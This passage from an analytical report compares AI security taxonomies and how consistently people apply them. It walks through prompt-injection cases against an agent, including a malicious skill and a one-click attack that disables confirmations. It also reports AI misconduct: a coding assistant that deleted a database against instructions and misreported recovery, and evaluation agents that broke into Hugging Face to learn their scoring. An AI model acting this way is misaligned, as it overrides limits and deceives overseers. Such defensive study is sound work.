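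The next day's case involved a "skill", an add-on that users can download from a public registry. Researchers published one containing a hidden malicious prompt to show that a skill need not break into a computer if a prompt can make the agent do the damage. They also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it had more than 4,000 recorded downloads within an hour.

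On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a link to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the user's whole computer. Two days later, the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text on a web page could make the agent run a program and add the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending commands remotely.

MITRE broke these stories into steps and gave each step a tactic and a technique. The case of the single click is the easiest to follow. Matched with the labels in MITRE's table, it looks like this:

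| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The user follows a link to a malicious page | Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| The attacker changes the agent's settings so that it stops asking the user for confirmation | Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Commands break out of the agent's contained environment and run on the computer itself | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host |

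The labels let teams compare cases that look unrelated. An attacker who finds an open control panel and one who hides text in a web page both end up using the agent's own tools. MITRE names three kinds of technique as common across the investigation: prompt injection (direct and indirect), AI agent tool invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. In response, developers can limit which tools an agent may use after it has read untrusted material, and analysts can set an alert for any change to its settings.

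The labels were less useful to defenders for the single-click attack, because in February MITRE's table still listed the mitigations for all three techniques above as under investigation. However, the flaw had an ordinary vulnerability number, CVE-2026-25253, tied to particular versions of OpenClaw, so a user's best first step was to check which version they were running. Someone trained only in AI attacks might have looked for a prompt injection instead.

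MITRE draws stronger conclusions from the four cases than they support. It proposes using the most frequent techniques to identify the most likely vulnerabilities, and a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. Sundar's announcement likewise says that the team deduced the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". But researchers carried out all four attacks, so the cases contain no evidence about what adversaries rely on. Security researchers tend to look for new and striking attacks, while a thief might simply use a stolen password. With only four cases, a technique also needs to appear just two or three times to count as common.

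MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but then says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. It presumably means that the investigation was the first to record the seven. Several other techniques in its table, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, had been in ATLAS since September 2025.

Even so, the investigation is a good example of how quickly a shared vocabulary can help. Within a week of the last demonstration, anyone responsible for an agent had a one-page table of steps to check. OpenClaw's own community has since adopted the vocabulary for its draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*. The consultancy Thoughtworks also favours ATLAS. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box to tick. This is a practitioner's impression, but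 it comes from people who work with many development teams.

### The OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications

ATLAS is far too long for most developers to learn, but OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications fits on a poster. Its third version came out in early August 2026. The table below lists the entries and their positions in the previous edition, as reported in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary.

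| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Harmful actions by a system with too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Untrustworthy models, data or software from outside |
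| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted training data or models, including through fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Heavy use that stops the service, runs up costs or copies the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output believable enough to influence a decision or action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other unseen material |
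| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the numerical indexes that software uses to find relevant documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software acting on the model's output without checking it |

Entry 8 used to be called "system prompt leakage". OWASP widened it because developers also put tool descriptions, company policies and sometimes passwords where the model can read them. It advises assuming that a user can discover all of this.

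The list covers only applications built on language models, so it has no entry for evasion. Bank staff trained only on this list would have no name for an attack in which someone alters a transaction to get past the bank's fraud detector.

The ten entries are also different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a vulnerability, information disclosure is a harm, and misinformation is a failure mode that needs no attacker. The e-mail assistant could appear under three headings, because an outsider injects a prompt, the assistant has a forwarding permission it should not have, and confidential mail leaks. This overlap does little damage when a developer is checking a design, and may even help, since any of the three headings could lead to the problem, but it causes more trouble for anyone counting incidents.

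### Votes and incidents

OWASP relied on practitioners' judgment for earlier editions of its list. In 2026 it checked their vote against a record of incidents for the first time. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort into categories. The project leaders gave the vote three quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the incident data one quarter, so that one unusual year could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

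Prompt injection came top in the vote, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP explains that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

That may be right, but the data cannot confirm it. Practitioners may instead overestimate the danger because prompt injection is famous, or victims may fail to notice it, like the recruiter who reads a summary of a doctored CV and sees nothing odd. Vulnerability databases are also designed to record faults in particular versions of particular products, so they are poorly suited to a weakness that every language model shares. Much may also depend on how the classifiers treated cases like the e-mail assistant, since filing them under disclosure or excessive agency would make prompt injection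 seem rarer than it is.

The training staff need depends on which explanation applies. If defences are working, staff should keep doing what they do, but if victims don't notice the attacks, staff need to learn what to look for. An organisation could get some idea of which is true by planting harmless injections in its own documents and seeing whether anyone reports them.

Invicti optimistically takes low counts to mean that the defences are working. This is harder to reconcile with what Wilson told ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if the useful defences lie outside the model. An injection that fools an assistant with no power to do harm would succeed technically but never become an incident. This fits OWASP's main recommendation, which is to accept that somebody will fool the model and build the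 surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. David C gives the same advice for the NCSC.

Misinformation shows the opposite disagreement, and the widest gap on the list. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. It moved up only two places because the data had a low weight. Security staff may underrate misinformation because there is often no attacker and false answers seem like somebody else's problem. False answers become a security matter when software acts on them. In Invicti's example, an assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files a ticket, and an engineer loses three hours to it. Misinformation may also be overrepresented in the record, because anyone can recognise and complain about a false answer, while recognising a poisoned model takes some expertise.

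The vote and the data agree much better on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. ReversingLabs quotes one dissenter, Larry Maccherone of the software firm Lumenize, who argues that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. He says security teams should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes, because nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates it afresh each time. Fast detection is useful, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger, so it is safer to deny the agent permission to take them.

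The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the group within OWASP that produces the list, reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a design change. The new edition has an appendix that maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, and states which version of each it used. This helps firms whose developers learn from OWASP and whose analysts write reports in MITRE's terms.

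### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to the 2026 language-model list, that list applies when a model is a component of an application, and the agentic list applies when the model acts on its own, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. Many products need both lists.

The first entry on the agentic list is *agent goal hijack*, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, usually by prompt injection. The next five are tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, and memory and context poisoning. The last four are insecure communication between agents; cascading failures, in which an error spreads from one agent or system to others; human-agent trust exploitation, which takes advantage of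 people's readiness to approve whatever a confident assistant proposes; and rogue agents.

The agentic list grew out of a taxonomy of threats to agents that OWASP began publishing in February 2025, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). At the launch, the project said that more than 100 people had contributed over more than a year. The expert reviewers included staff from the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and Zenity.

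John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, described the list as "grounded in real-world attacks". But Zenity's *AMA Webinar*, an advertisement for a session with people who wrote a later OWASP report, says most of the risks from agents were still hypothetical in 2025. The list probably combined observed attacks with predictions. Including predictions was reasonable when companies were about to connect agents to their systems, but the list's ranking should carry less weight than the ranking in the 2026 language-model list, which OWASP at least compared with incidents.

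Zenity also supplied techniques to ATLAS, and its co-founder Michael Bargury helps lead OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. OWASP's newest sponsors include the security vendors F5 and WitnessAI, and Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, another vendor. Such involvement is normal in security, where vendors hold much of the expertise. However, when ATLAS and OWASP both emphasise an attack on agents, the same people may have supplied both entries, so a manager can't assume that two independent sources agree.

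*Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, a January 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, recommends using the list as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling and for explaining to colleagues why existing controls fall short. It cites no team that has tried this and compared the results.

### Advisories on 53 projects

In June 2026, OWASP followed the agentic list with version 2.01 of *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, which collects vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the main figures. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28 were coding agents (agents that write and run software). These five had the most security advisories, which are public notices of a flaw:

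| Project | Kind | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

Coding agents make up more than half of the projects tracked, but the two in the table have 33 of the 118 advisories, or 28%. This seems to contradict Help Net Security's claim that the dominance of coding agents shows up in these counts.

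The table's counts are also not adjusted for the number of users, so they don't rank the projects by danger. If n8n had ten times as many users as Roo-Code, its 57 advisories would amount to about half as many per user. The counts also depend on how many people look for flaws and on each project's policy on publishing them, so a company that quietly repairs its mistakes will look safer than one that announces every repair. An advisory records a flaw, which somebody may have fixed before any attacker found it. A purchasing manager would learn more by asking how quickly each project repairs its flaws.

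OWASP also maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic list. The mapping shows that prompt injection can contribute to these problems, but not how often it does, so it does not support Help Net Security's headline claim that prompt injection drives most failures of agents in production. Two months later, OWASP's own incident data would have left prompt injection out of the top ten for language-model applications. The two findings are compatible because a technique can contribute to many kinds of problem without causing most incidents.

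Some individual incidents are more instructive than the counts. In March 2026, attackers put backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, on a public software repository. These versions were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times, though the number of victims is probably lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. An autonomous attack bot had used a badly configured build system at another company to obtain the password-like token for publishing the package. The bot was new, but it exploited an ordinary weakness, and training on prompt injection would not have helped.

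Another package, postmark-mcp, let agents send e-mail. Its publisher released 15 clean versions before adding a single line that leaked data. A developer who carefully checked the package when choosing it would have found nothing wrong, so this kind of check belongs in the maintenance phase as well.

In a 2025 incident at the software company Replit, a coding assistant deleted a production database after being told to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved, but OWASP concludes that organisations can no longer keep AI safety and AI security in separate teams when a system acts on live data, because an attacker could exploit the same permissions that made the accident possible. ATLAS covers little of this because it describes adversaries, whereas Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes includes faults of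 this kind.

Help Net Security also describes two rules of thumb that are easier to teach than any of these catalogues. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One injected prompt can make such an agent send the data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two of these properties without supervision but requires human approval if it has all three. The e-mail assistant has all three, but would have only two without its forwarding permission. A developer can work that out without knowing any ATLAS identifiers, though someone still has to recognise that incoming e-mail is untrusted content.

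## Do the taxonomies agree, and do people classify the same event alike?

In November 2026, CISA revised the online form for reporting cyber incidents. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the form uses terms from ATT&CK so that analysts can compare reports and notice when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign. Such comparisons depend on people describing the same attack in the same terms. People describing an attack on an AI system can choose from several taxonomies, and two people using the same taxonomy may still classify the attack differently.

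### One event in five vocabularies

Suppose a company screens job applications with an AI agent that can search the applicant database and send e-mail. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent follows it, e-mailing other applicants' names, addresses and salary histories to someone outside the company.

The table below gives labels a careful analyst might choose and the entry a risk analyst might write in the company's risk register. The NIST numbers come from a table in which Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their list of attacks to NIST's.

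| Vocabulary | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (March 2025) | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and compromising connected resources (.039), with privacy as the goal | The agent's permission to send e-mail, and how many people the leak affected |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Why the agent had access to the data, and the harm to applicants |
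| OWASP list for language-model applications | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency | The order of events, and whether the instruction came from a user or a document |
| OWASP list for agents | Agent goal hijack, and tool misuse and exploitation | The fact that personal data left the company |
| Risk register | Unauthorised disclosure of applicants' personal data, with possible fines, claims and loss of reputation | How the attack worked, and therefore what to fix |

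The labels are compatible, but people in different roles need different ones. A developer needs to know that the agent had a permission it didn't need, and only "excessive agency" identifies this directly. A security analyst can search the logs for the two ATLAS steps. Whoever has to notify the applicants needs the risk register entry and the number of victims, which none of the taxonomies requires anyone to record. A company that kept only one of these labels would have to investigate again when somebody in another role asked a question.

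Careful analysts could also disagree within a single taxonomy. NIST has a separate number for leaking information from user interactions (.036), which an analyst might prefer if the recruiter had typed some of the data into the agent. It also has one for misaligned outputs (.027), which Kiribuchi and colleagues say describes the same attack as .015 in terms of a different objective. In ATLAS, an analyst might choose "LLM Data Leakage" (AML.T0057) instead of exfiltration through a tool.

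### Attacks missing from the catalogues

Kiribuchi and colleagues sorted attacks into eleven types by technical method and ignored the attacker's goal, because they wanted classes that don't overlap. Their single type for data poisoning corresponds to five numbered entries in NIST's taxonomy, and their type for prompt injection to six. Conversely, NIST's class of reconstruction attacks covers three of their privacy attacks. A company that has recorded a year of incidents in one taxonomy therefore can't convert its figures to the other with a lookup table, and would have to read the cases again to reclassify them.

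They also found attacks that had no counterpart at all. ATLAS had no entry for five of them:

- attribute inference, which reveals an unknown characteristic of a person in the training data
- property inference
- prompt stealing, which recovers the prompt behind a generated text or image
- adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains a model for a harmful purpose
- Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring cells again and again

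NIST had no class for adversarial fine-tuning or code injection, such as malicious code in a model file. Kiribuchi and colleagues used ATLAS as of about June 2025, and MITRE has since added dozens of techniques, so some of these gaps may have closed.

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of harms involving AI) and 55 from research papers. They used a language model to extract the attackers' methods from more than 300 articles. They report several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces and the leakage of memorised training data.

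But the mapping by Kiribuchi and colleagues shows that ATLAS already had techniques called "Extract ML Model" and "LLM Data Leakage". Foundjem and colleagues may have counted new variants of these as missing threats. The number of gaps in a catalogue depends partly on how finely one divides the subject, so the count alone isn't very informative. The results extracted by Foundjem and colleagues also need checking by hand. They give GPT-2, a text model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a different design used mainly for images.

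*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to systems of AI agents. OWASP's agentic project came first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 52.8% for ATLAS. These figures include indirect guidance. OWASP offered a direct and specific mitigation for only 14.5% of the threats (about 28), and ATLAS for 9.8% (about 19). A manager who is told that a framework "covers" most threats to agents should ask which of these two measures the claim is based on.

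A framework can also lack a single clear category for a threat. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect agents to tools), gives the example of a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after people trust it. This fits several entries on OWASP's agentic list but matches none precisely. In one real case, the postmark-mcp package began leaking data after 15 clean versions. One team could file it under supply chain vulnerabilities and another under tool misuse, and neither would find the other's report by searching for its own label.

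### A call for fewer frameworks, and a new one

Security teams lose time reconciling terms when frameworks overlap, according to *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a review by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). It gives the example of "Model Security" in NIST's work, which overlaps with "ML Attack Staging" in ATLAS. The review doesn't estimate how much time is lost, but its contributors included security staff from Google, Amazon, IBM, Dell and PayPal, who are well placed to know. They concluded in July 2025 that the field needed "framework convergence, not proliferation", with unified taxonomies of AI threats.

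Five months later Cisco, whose employees had helped to lead and write that review, published its own framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It has close matches for both halves of the doctored CV attack, "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling", and a subtechnique for rug pulls.

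Cisco's taxonomy combines security with safety because an attacker may use a jailbreak to obtain harmful content. Of its 112 subtechniques, 25 are kinds of content, such as hate speech or unauthorised medical advice, and most of the rest are methods of attack. A chatbot that invents a refund policy without any prompting would fall under "Hallucinations / Misinformation", even though the top level of the hierarchy lists attackers' goals. People can learn to use such a list, but they would have to remember that some of the events it classifies as attacks don't involve an attacker.

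The report compares Cisco's framework with others on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists get one "yes" each. Cisco chose the dimensions and did the grading, so the comparison mainly describes what Cisco set out to build. Some grades are also doubtful. ATLAS gets a "no" for multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents to it three months earlier.

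Chang and colleagues use their identifiers inconsistently, which is a bigger problem for a shared vocabulary. OB-002 means data theft in the explanatory text but jailbreak in the appendix, and OB-005 changes from system manipulation to persistence. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in one place and goal manipulation in the other. Cisco keeps an up-to-date version online, and anyone who copied identifiers from the December 2025 report should check them against it.

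### Huwyler's nine domains and "100%" coverage

Most of these frameworks give limited help to risk analysts, who have to estimate what an attack would cost. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) addresses this gap by linking threats to kinds of business loss. Its nine domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Each maps to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, to legal costs, or to reputational damage. A company can then estimate how often each threat occurs and how much it costs, simulate many possible years, and decide how much money to hold in reserve.

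This is a sensible aim, and including biases and drift helps because they can cost a company money without any attack. But the estimate depends on which domain the analyst picks. The doctored CV is a prompt injection, which Huwyler places under misuse, where the impact is mainly on reputation and legal costs. It also involves "personal data leakage", which falls under privacy and maps mainly to confidentiality and legal losses. An analyst could also classify it as "data exfiltration", under intellectual property. Two analysts could enter the same event into the model as different kinds of loss.

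Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and reports that all of them fitted, which the abstract calls "100% classification coverage". The paper mentions no second coder and gives no measure of agreement. It also contradicts itself on several points:

| Question | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| How many sub-threats are there? | 53, in the abstract | 52, in the method section |
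| When did the incidents happen? | 2019 to 2025 | Reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 |
| Which failures were commonest? | Unreliable outputs and biases | Misuse (81 cases, 61%), then unreliable outputs (36 cases, 27%) |

The printed lists of sub-threats add up to 53, so the figure of 52 is probably an error. A more serious problem is that the method section and the detailed results disagree about the most common failures. The detailed results put supply chain third with seven cases, which leaves only nine for the other six domains. Biases can't have been among the leading domains in that count, and Huwyler also notes how few bias cases there were. The detailed results are more credible because they include case counts, but a training manager who read only the method section would put the wrong subject near the top of the course.

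Even a flawless count would not show that people can use the taxonomy reliably, meaning that different people put the same incident in the same class. Full coverage shows only that every incident fits at least one class, which would also be true of a taxonomy with a single class called "AI problem". Broad or overlapping classes can improve coverage while making reliability worse. For example, if a developer downloads a free model that contains a backdoor, the incident could fall under several classes in Huwyler's taxonomy: "model backdooring" or "tainted open-source models" under poisoning, "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain, or perhaps "backdoor attack (user-side)" under misuse. A coder working alone would never discover this problem, because they only have to classify the incident once.

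### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who classify the same cases independently reach the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

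Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which the two people agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether the cause was prompt injection.

| | Ben: prompt injection | Ben: something else |
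|---|---|---|
| Ana: prompt injection | 12 | 8 |
| Ana: something else | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 reports, so p<sub>o</sub> = 0.84. Each used the label "prompt injection" for 20% of the reports. By chance they would both choose it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both choose "something else" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so p<sub>e</sub> = 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

The agreement rate of 84% is high mostly because many of the reports obviously had nothing to do with prompt injection. Of the 28 reports that at least one of them called prompt injection, Ana and Ben agreed on only 12. If the company wanted to know whether such attacks were increasing, it would get a very different list of cases depending on who had read the reports.

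The correction for chance agreement can be large in real data too. In *AiCEF* (2022), a project on generating material for cyber exercises, two annotators sorted 24,594 words from incident reports into four categories. They agreed on more than 99% of the words, but would have agreed on about 77% by chance because most words were irrelevant. Kappa was still 0.98, since picking out a victim's name is much easier than deciding what kind of attack occurred.

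### What studies of agreement have found

ATT&CK is a useful comparison for the AI taxonomies because security staff have used it for years and several groups have measured how consistently people apply it. Three recent studies all reported kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports the best agreement, a kappa of 0.76 for labelling techniques in sentences from threat reports, measured before disagreements were resolved. The annotators used written guidelines and practice examples. They sometimes disagreed when a sentence made the attacker's aim clear but not the method, because some chose the most likely technique and others left the sentence unlabelled. The same thing could easily happen with the CV if a log shows that data left the company but not which tool sent it.

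*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, 57% of which reached the researchers' own threshold of 0.7. The annotators had already gone back over 981 sentences with low agreement, so these figures probably overstate how well two people would agree at the first attempt. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.67, but the two researchers were judging whether existing ATT&CK labels were right, which is easier than choosing one from a list of more than 200.

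Automated labelling also often confuses neighbouring techniques. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), a third of the errors were between techniques with similar meanings, and about four fifths of those were between techniques that shared a tactic. Mixing up techniques that share a tactic matters less to someone who only needs to know the tactic, meaning the attacker's aim. A team unsure of its labels could therefore report the tactic and leave the technique blank.

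Trained researchers working with a mature catalogue agree fairly well but far from perfectly. Busy developers using a newer one would probably agree less, though only testing would show how much less.

Studies of AI incidents have mostly measured agreement on questions that don't involve attacks. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for example, reports a kappa of 0.89 for the causes of faults in services that run AI models, based on 31 incidents, only four categories and a rulebook that the raters had revised after a pilot. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 for a taxonomy of failures in measuring AI systems. The second annotator worked only from the definitions, which is a good test of them, but labelled just 20 incidents and had written work that the paper cites. Even if the true rate of agreement were only about 86%, two people would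 agree on all 20 incidents about one time in 20.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children, is a better model for such a check. The researchers drew 150 incidents at random and calculated agreement before the coders discussed their differences, so the result reflects the coders' independent judgements.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people classify the same AI attack alike. The researchers designed a form for reporting AI security incidents, based on calls with twelve experts, and ETSI later chose it as the basis for a standard. Three coders filled it in for five incidents. The researchers compared the answers using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. If one coder ticks "privacy"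 and "legal" and another ticks "privacy" and "reputation", the index is one third. The researchers conclude that different coders identify similar topics but disagree most about harm.

This is encouraging, but five incidents are very few, and the Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement. The form also asks for many details about the system and the incident, so agreement on it would not show that people agree on the class of attack. ETSI's decision shows only that a standards body found the taxonomy promising, though Bieringer and colleagues treat it as proof that the taxonomy is useful.

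The OWASP incident data from the previous section provides indirect evidence. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), three language models labelled the incidents and a human reviewer checked a sample. The reviewer first judged each sampled incident without seeing the models' votes. The share of the models' labels that were correct ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain to 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

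Accuracy depended on how clearly each definition separated a class from its neighbours. It was only 31% for hidden context exposure, because the models confused this class with prompt injection. Many real incidents involve both, since an attacker may expose the system prompt to write a better injection. Lambros and Wilson call the boundary "clear in the taxonomy and blurred in practice". Human analysts would probably have trouble with it too, although this test compared models with one person and did not compare people with each other.

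Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26% of the existing labels. They call this corroboration, but it looks more like a warning, particularly for companies that want to label incidents such as the doctored CV automatically. The set is small and came from a different source, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

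The kappa of 0.20 in their abstract measures how well the practitioners' ranking of risks matches the ranking from incidents. It does not measure whether two people would label an incident alike. The practitioners' ranking makes up three quarters of the final score, but it came from a survey with only about 29 respondents.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often people independently give the same NIST, ATLAS or OWASP label to the same attack on an AI system. The central claim for these taxonomies, that they provide a common language, therefore hasn't been tested directly. Existing incident records can't easily replace such a study. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that classification labels in the AI Incident Database are optional and that contributors fill them in inconsistently.

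An organisation could run a small, inexpensive test of its own by asking a developer, a security analyst and a risk analyst to label the same 30 short incident descriptions separately. Thirty cases would give only a rough estimate of kappa, but the disagreements would immediately show which definitions need an example or a rule.

### Attacks only, or every failure?

People may also disagree about whether an event belongs in the taxonomy at all. CoSAI leaves out bias, hallucinations and harmful content to concentrate on security. Bieringer and colleagues also restrict their form to security and regard the unethical use of AI as fundamentally different, because it has no attacker. Huwyler and Cisco include both attacks and other failures.

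There is a good case for a narrow scope. Security staff look for an intruder, preserve evidence and warn other possible victims, which helps little when a model has become less accurate. A short list is also easier to learn. But the person who first notices a problem rarely knows its cause. If a recruitment agent sends out applicants' data, the cause could be a hidden instruction, a programming mistake or the agent's own poor judgment. The company should cut off the agent's access to e-mail in all three cases.

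NIST has not settled how to classify AI incidents. At a workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed how to handle these incidents, including consistent terminology for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans one part of its updated guidance for cybersecurity incidents and is considering another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Nelson (2026) noted in the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system can be the victim in an incident or have other roles, such as deceiving people on an attacker's behalf.

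AI systems can also be the attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

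This event is hard to place in most of the taxonomies. NIST and ATLAS classify attacks on AI systems, but here AI agents were the attackers. An analyst could use ATT&CK to describe what happened at Hugging Face, but not why a company's own agents did it. The best fit is the entry for rogue agents in OWASP's agentic list. None of Huwyler's nine domains clearly fits. The closest is misuse, which Huwyler defines as people using AI for unintended or malicious purposes, but nobody seems to have used the agents to attack Hugging Face. An analyst could still force the event into one of the domains and keep the coverage at 100%.

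In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident" for such events, where SI is the federal government's term for AI. According to an article in the National Law Review, the term applies when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit their task or keep them under human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

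The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* defines an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take. An action an agent takes in obeying a prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, even though the instructions came from an attacker. The table applies this definition to three events.

| Event | Who instructed the agent to do it? | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
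|---|---|---|---|
| The doctored CV | The applicant | Yes | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Yes, for Hugging Face | Yes, for OpenAI |
| Replit's coding assistant deleting a customer's database | Nobody; its instructions were to change nothing | Debatable, because data was lost but nobody attacked | Probably |

Hugging Face and OpenAI would therefore record the same event under different names, and both would be right. The July case also shows that "uninstructed" can require interpretation. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had presumably asked them to attack something other than Hugging Face.

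The agencies wrote the definition mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, where the main worry is an agent that exceeds its task. Leaving out prompt injection makes sense for that purpose. The definition is less suitable as a first label for incidents at an ordinary company, because the recruitment agent's outgoing e-mail would look the same with or without a hidden instruction. Staff might need days to find the instruction, and until then they couldn't say whether they were dealing with a control incident. An incident form could avoid this problem by asking separately what the agent did, what it harmed and who instructed it, and by accepting "not yet known" for the last question.

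## Interviews and surveys: what practitioners know about attacks on AI

A common name for an attack helps only people who know that the attack exists. Since 2020, several research groups have asked people who build AI systems what they know about attacks and how they defend against them. Many participants knew little and had done almost nothing to protect their systems. However, most samples were small, and most answers date from before companies routinely gave language models access to e-mail and other tools.

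### Interviews at large organisations and start-ups

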